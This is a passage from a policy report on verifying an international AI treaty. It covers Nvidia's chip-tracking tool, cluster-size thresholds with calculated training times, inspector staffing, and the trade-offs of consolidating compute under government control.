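Nvidia's free monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, estimates where chips are from the data they report and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person, reports Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

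A seller's own checks may not satisfy a government. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company under investigation over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

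The tool covers very little of the stock so far:

- It monitors just over 100,000 chips, about 0.3% of the 30 million in the world.
- Its cryptographic check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to a summary on daily.dev. In the earlier table for 2025, Blackwell made up 13% to 16% of physical chips and 38% of computing power. Both shares have probably risen since.
- Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. With all H100s and H200s added, coverage in the same table would reach 34% to 43% of chips and 63% of computing power.
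- Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips would need tools of their own.

These shares are this report's calculations and show what could be covered if every owner cooperated. The Chip Security Act would cover less, because it applies only to chips sent abroad and most AI computing power is in the United States.

Scher and colleagues don't think a treaty can rely on location reports from chips yet. They cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they see no significant progress since. If such mechanisms let inspectors visit each site every five years instead of every year, the staff needed for visits at MIRI's threshold would fall to between 2,800 and 7,600 (own calculation). Location reports would therefore reduce the staff needed to maintain a register, but creating it would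 still require a search.

### A higher threshold

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce the work, and whether it is safe is disputed. One reader of MIRI's proposal calculated how long 16 H100s would need for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known training runs. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilization, the answer is

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years.

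The reader argued that runs of this size had not yet caused a catastrophe, so the treaty could tolerate a slower route to them. If the aim were a wait of about 50 years, even with methods ten times as efficient, the limit would be about 64 H100s.

MIRI replied that the two sides disagreed mainly about the training limit, which MIRI sets at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the other side's. MIRI also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the reader's times. Another comment pointed out that methods had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

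The table shows the downside of each choice. It uses 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization and the even-spread illustration, which assumes no cluster is smaller than 16. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Sites | Staff for yearly visits | Computing power newly exempt | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the threshold | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
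| 16 | 56,000 | 14,000–38,000 | none | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 14,000 | 3,500–9,300 | 1.2 million | 6 months | 250 years |
| 100 | 9,000 | 2,300–6,000 | 1.6 million | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 960 | 240–640 | 3.7 million | 12 days | 16 years |

Raising the threshold from 16 to 64 H100-equivalents would cut the number of sites to track by three-quarters. It would also leave 1.2 million more H100-equivalents uninspected. A group that secretly linked ten sites of 64 H100-equivalents each could pass MIRI's training limit in under three weeks, assuming no efficiency loss from distributed training.

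The reader's allowance for better methods is the weak point, because if the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year, methods become ten times as efficient in about two years, not 50. After about five years of progress, the 250-year run in the table would take one year. With a threshold of 16 chips, that would happen about 15 months later (own calculation). So a fourfold difference in the threshold adds little time unless the treaty's ban on research works. If it did, a threshold of 64 chips would be much easier to defend.

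The two sides also worry about different dangers. Someone who thinks today's largest models are safe enough can set the threshold relative to them, but MIRI doesn't accept that the next model would also be safe.

A treaty could start with a cluster limit of 64 and lower it later. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limit. Inspectors would then have to find clusters that nobody had been tracking and that might have multiplied in the meantime. Starting with a lower limit would take more work at first but leave fewer unknown chips to find later.

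### Inspectors everywhere, or control in fewer hands

If small clusters stay where they are, foreign inspectors may end up in universities and small firms. Under the draft, anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in a week, would have to report the training code and data, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved the run in writing. Military and intelligence facilities could negotiate more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other owners might find this difference unfair.

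If sites were merged, inspectors would visit the host building instead of most of these owners. But the host, and whoever can give it orders, would then control machines that belong to many others. About a tenth of the world's computing power would have to move. If the five largest American companies hosted all of it, their share would rise from 71% to about 81% (own calculation). Consolidation would change the number of sites far more than it would change who holds the chips, because computing power is already so concentrated.

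Consolidation would give governments more control than it would give companies. Scher and colleagues want it partly because gathered chips are easier to watch and to disable if a state breaks the agreement. The web version of their notes, on If Anyone Builds It, uses "destroy" instead of "disable". The draft also allows devices that could switch chips off remotely on the orders of its American-Chinese council. A third country that moved its chips into a few declared buildings would have good reason to worry about this.

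Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralized computing and the monitoring of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company with little oversight might build a superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument will convince people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will compare the treaty with today's arrangements, in which a university can buy three servers without asking anyone.

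Export controls have already drawn similar complaints on a smaller scale. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and added more compliance work for honest buyers who had already passed background checks. He also said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped customers get chips. Small owners might likewise accept monitoring under a cap if registration gave them secure access to computing they would otherwise lose.

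Governments could also limit concentration by letting universities and small firms run shared facilities. About 370 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each would hold all the computing capacity now in small sites (own calculation), and the draft doesn't require the largest companies to run them.
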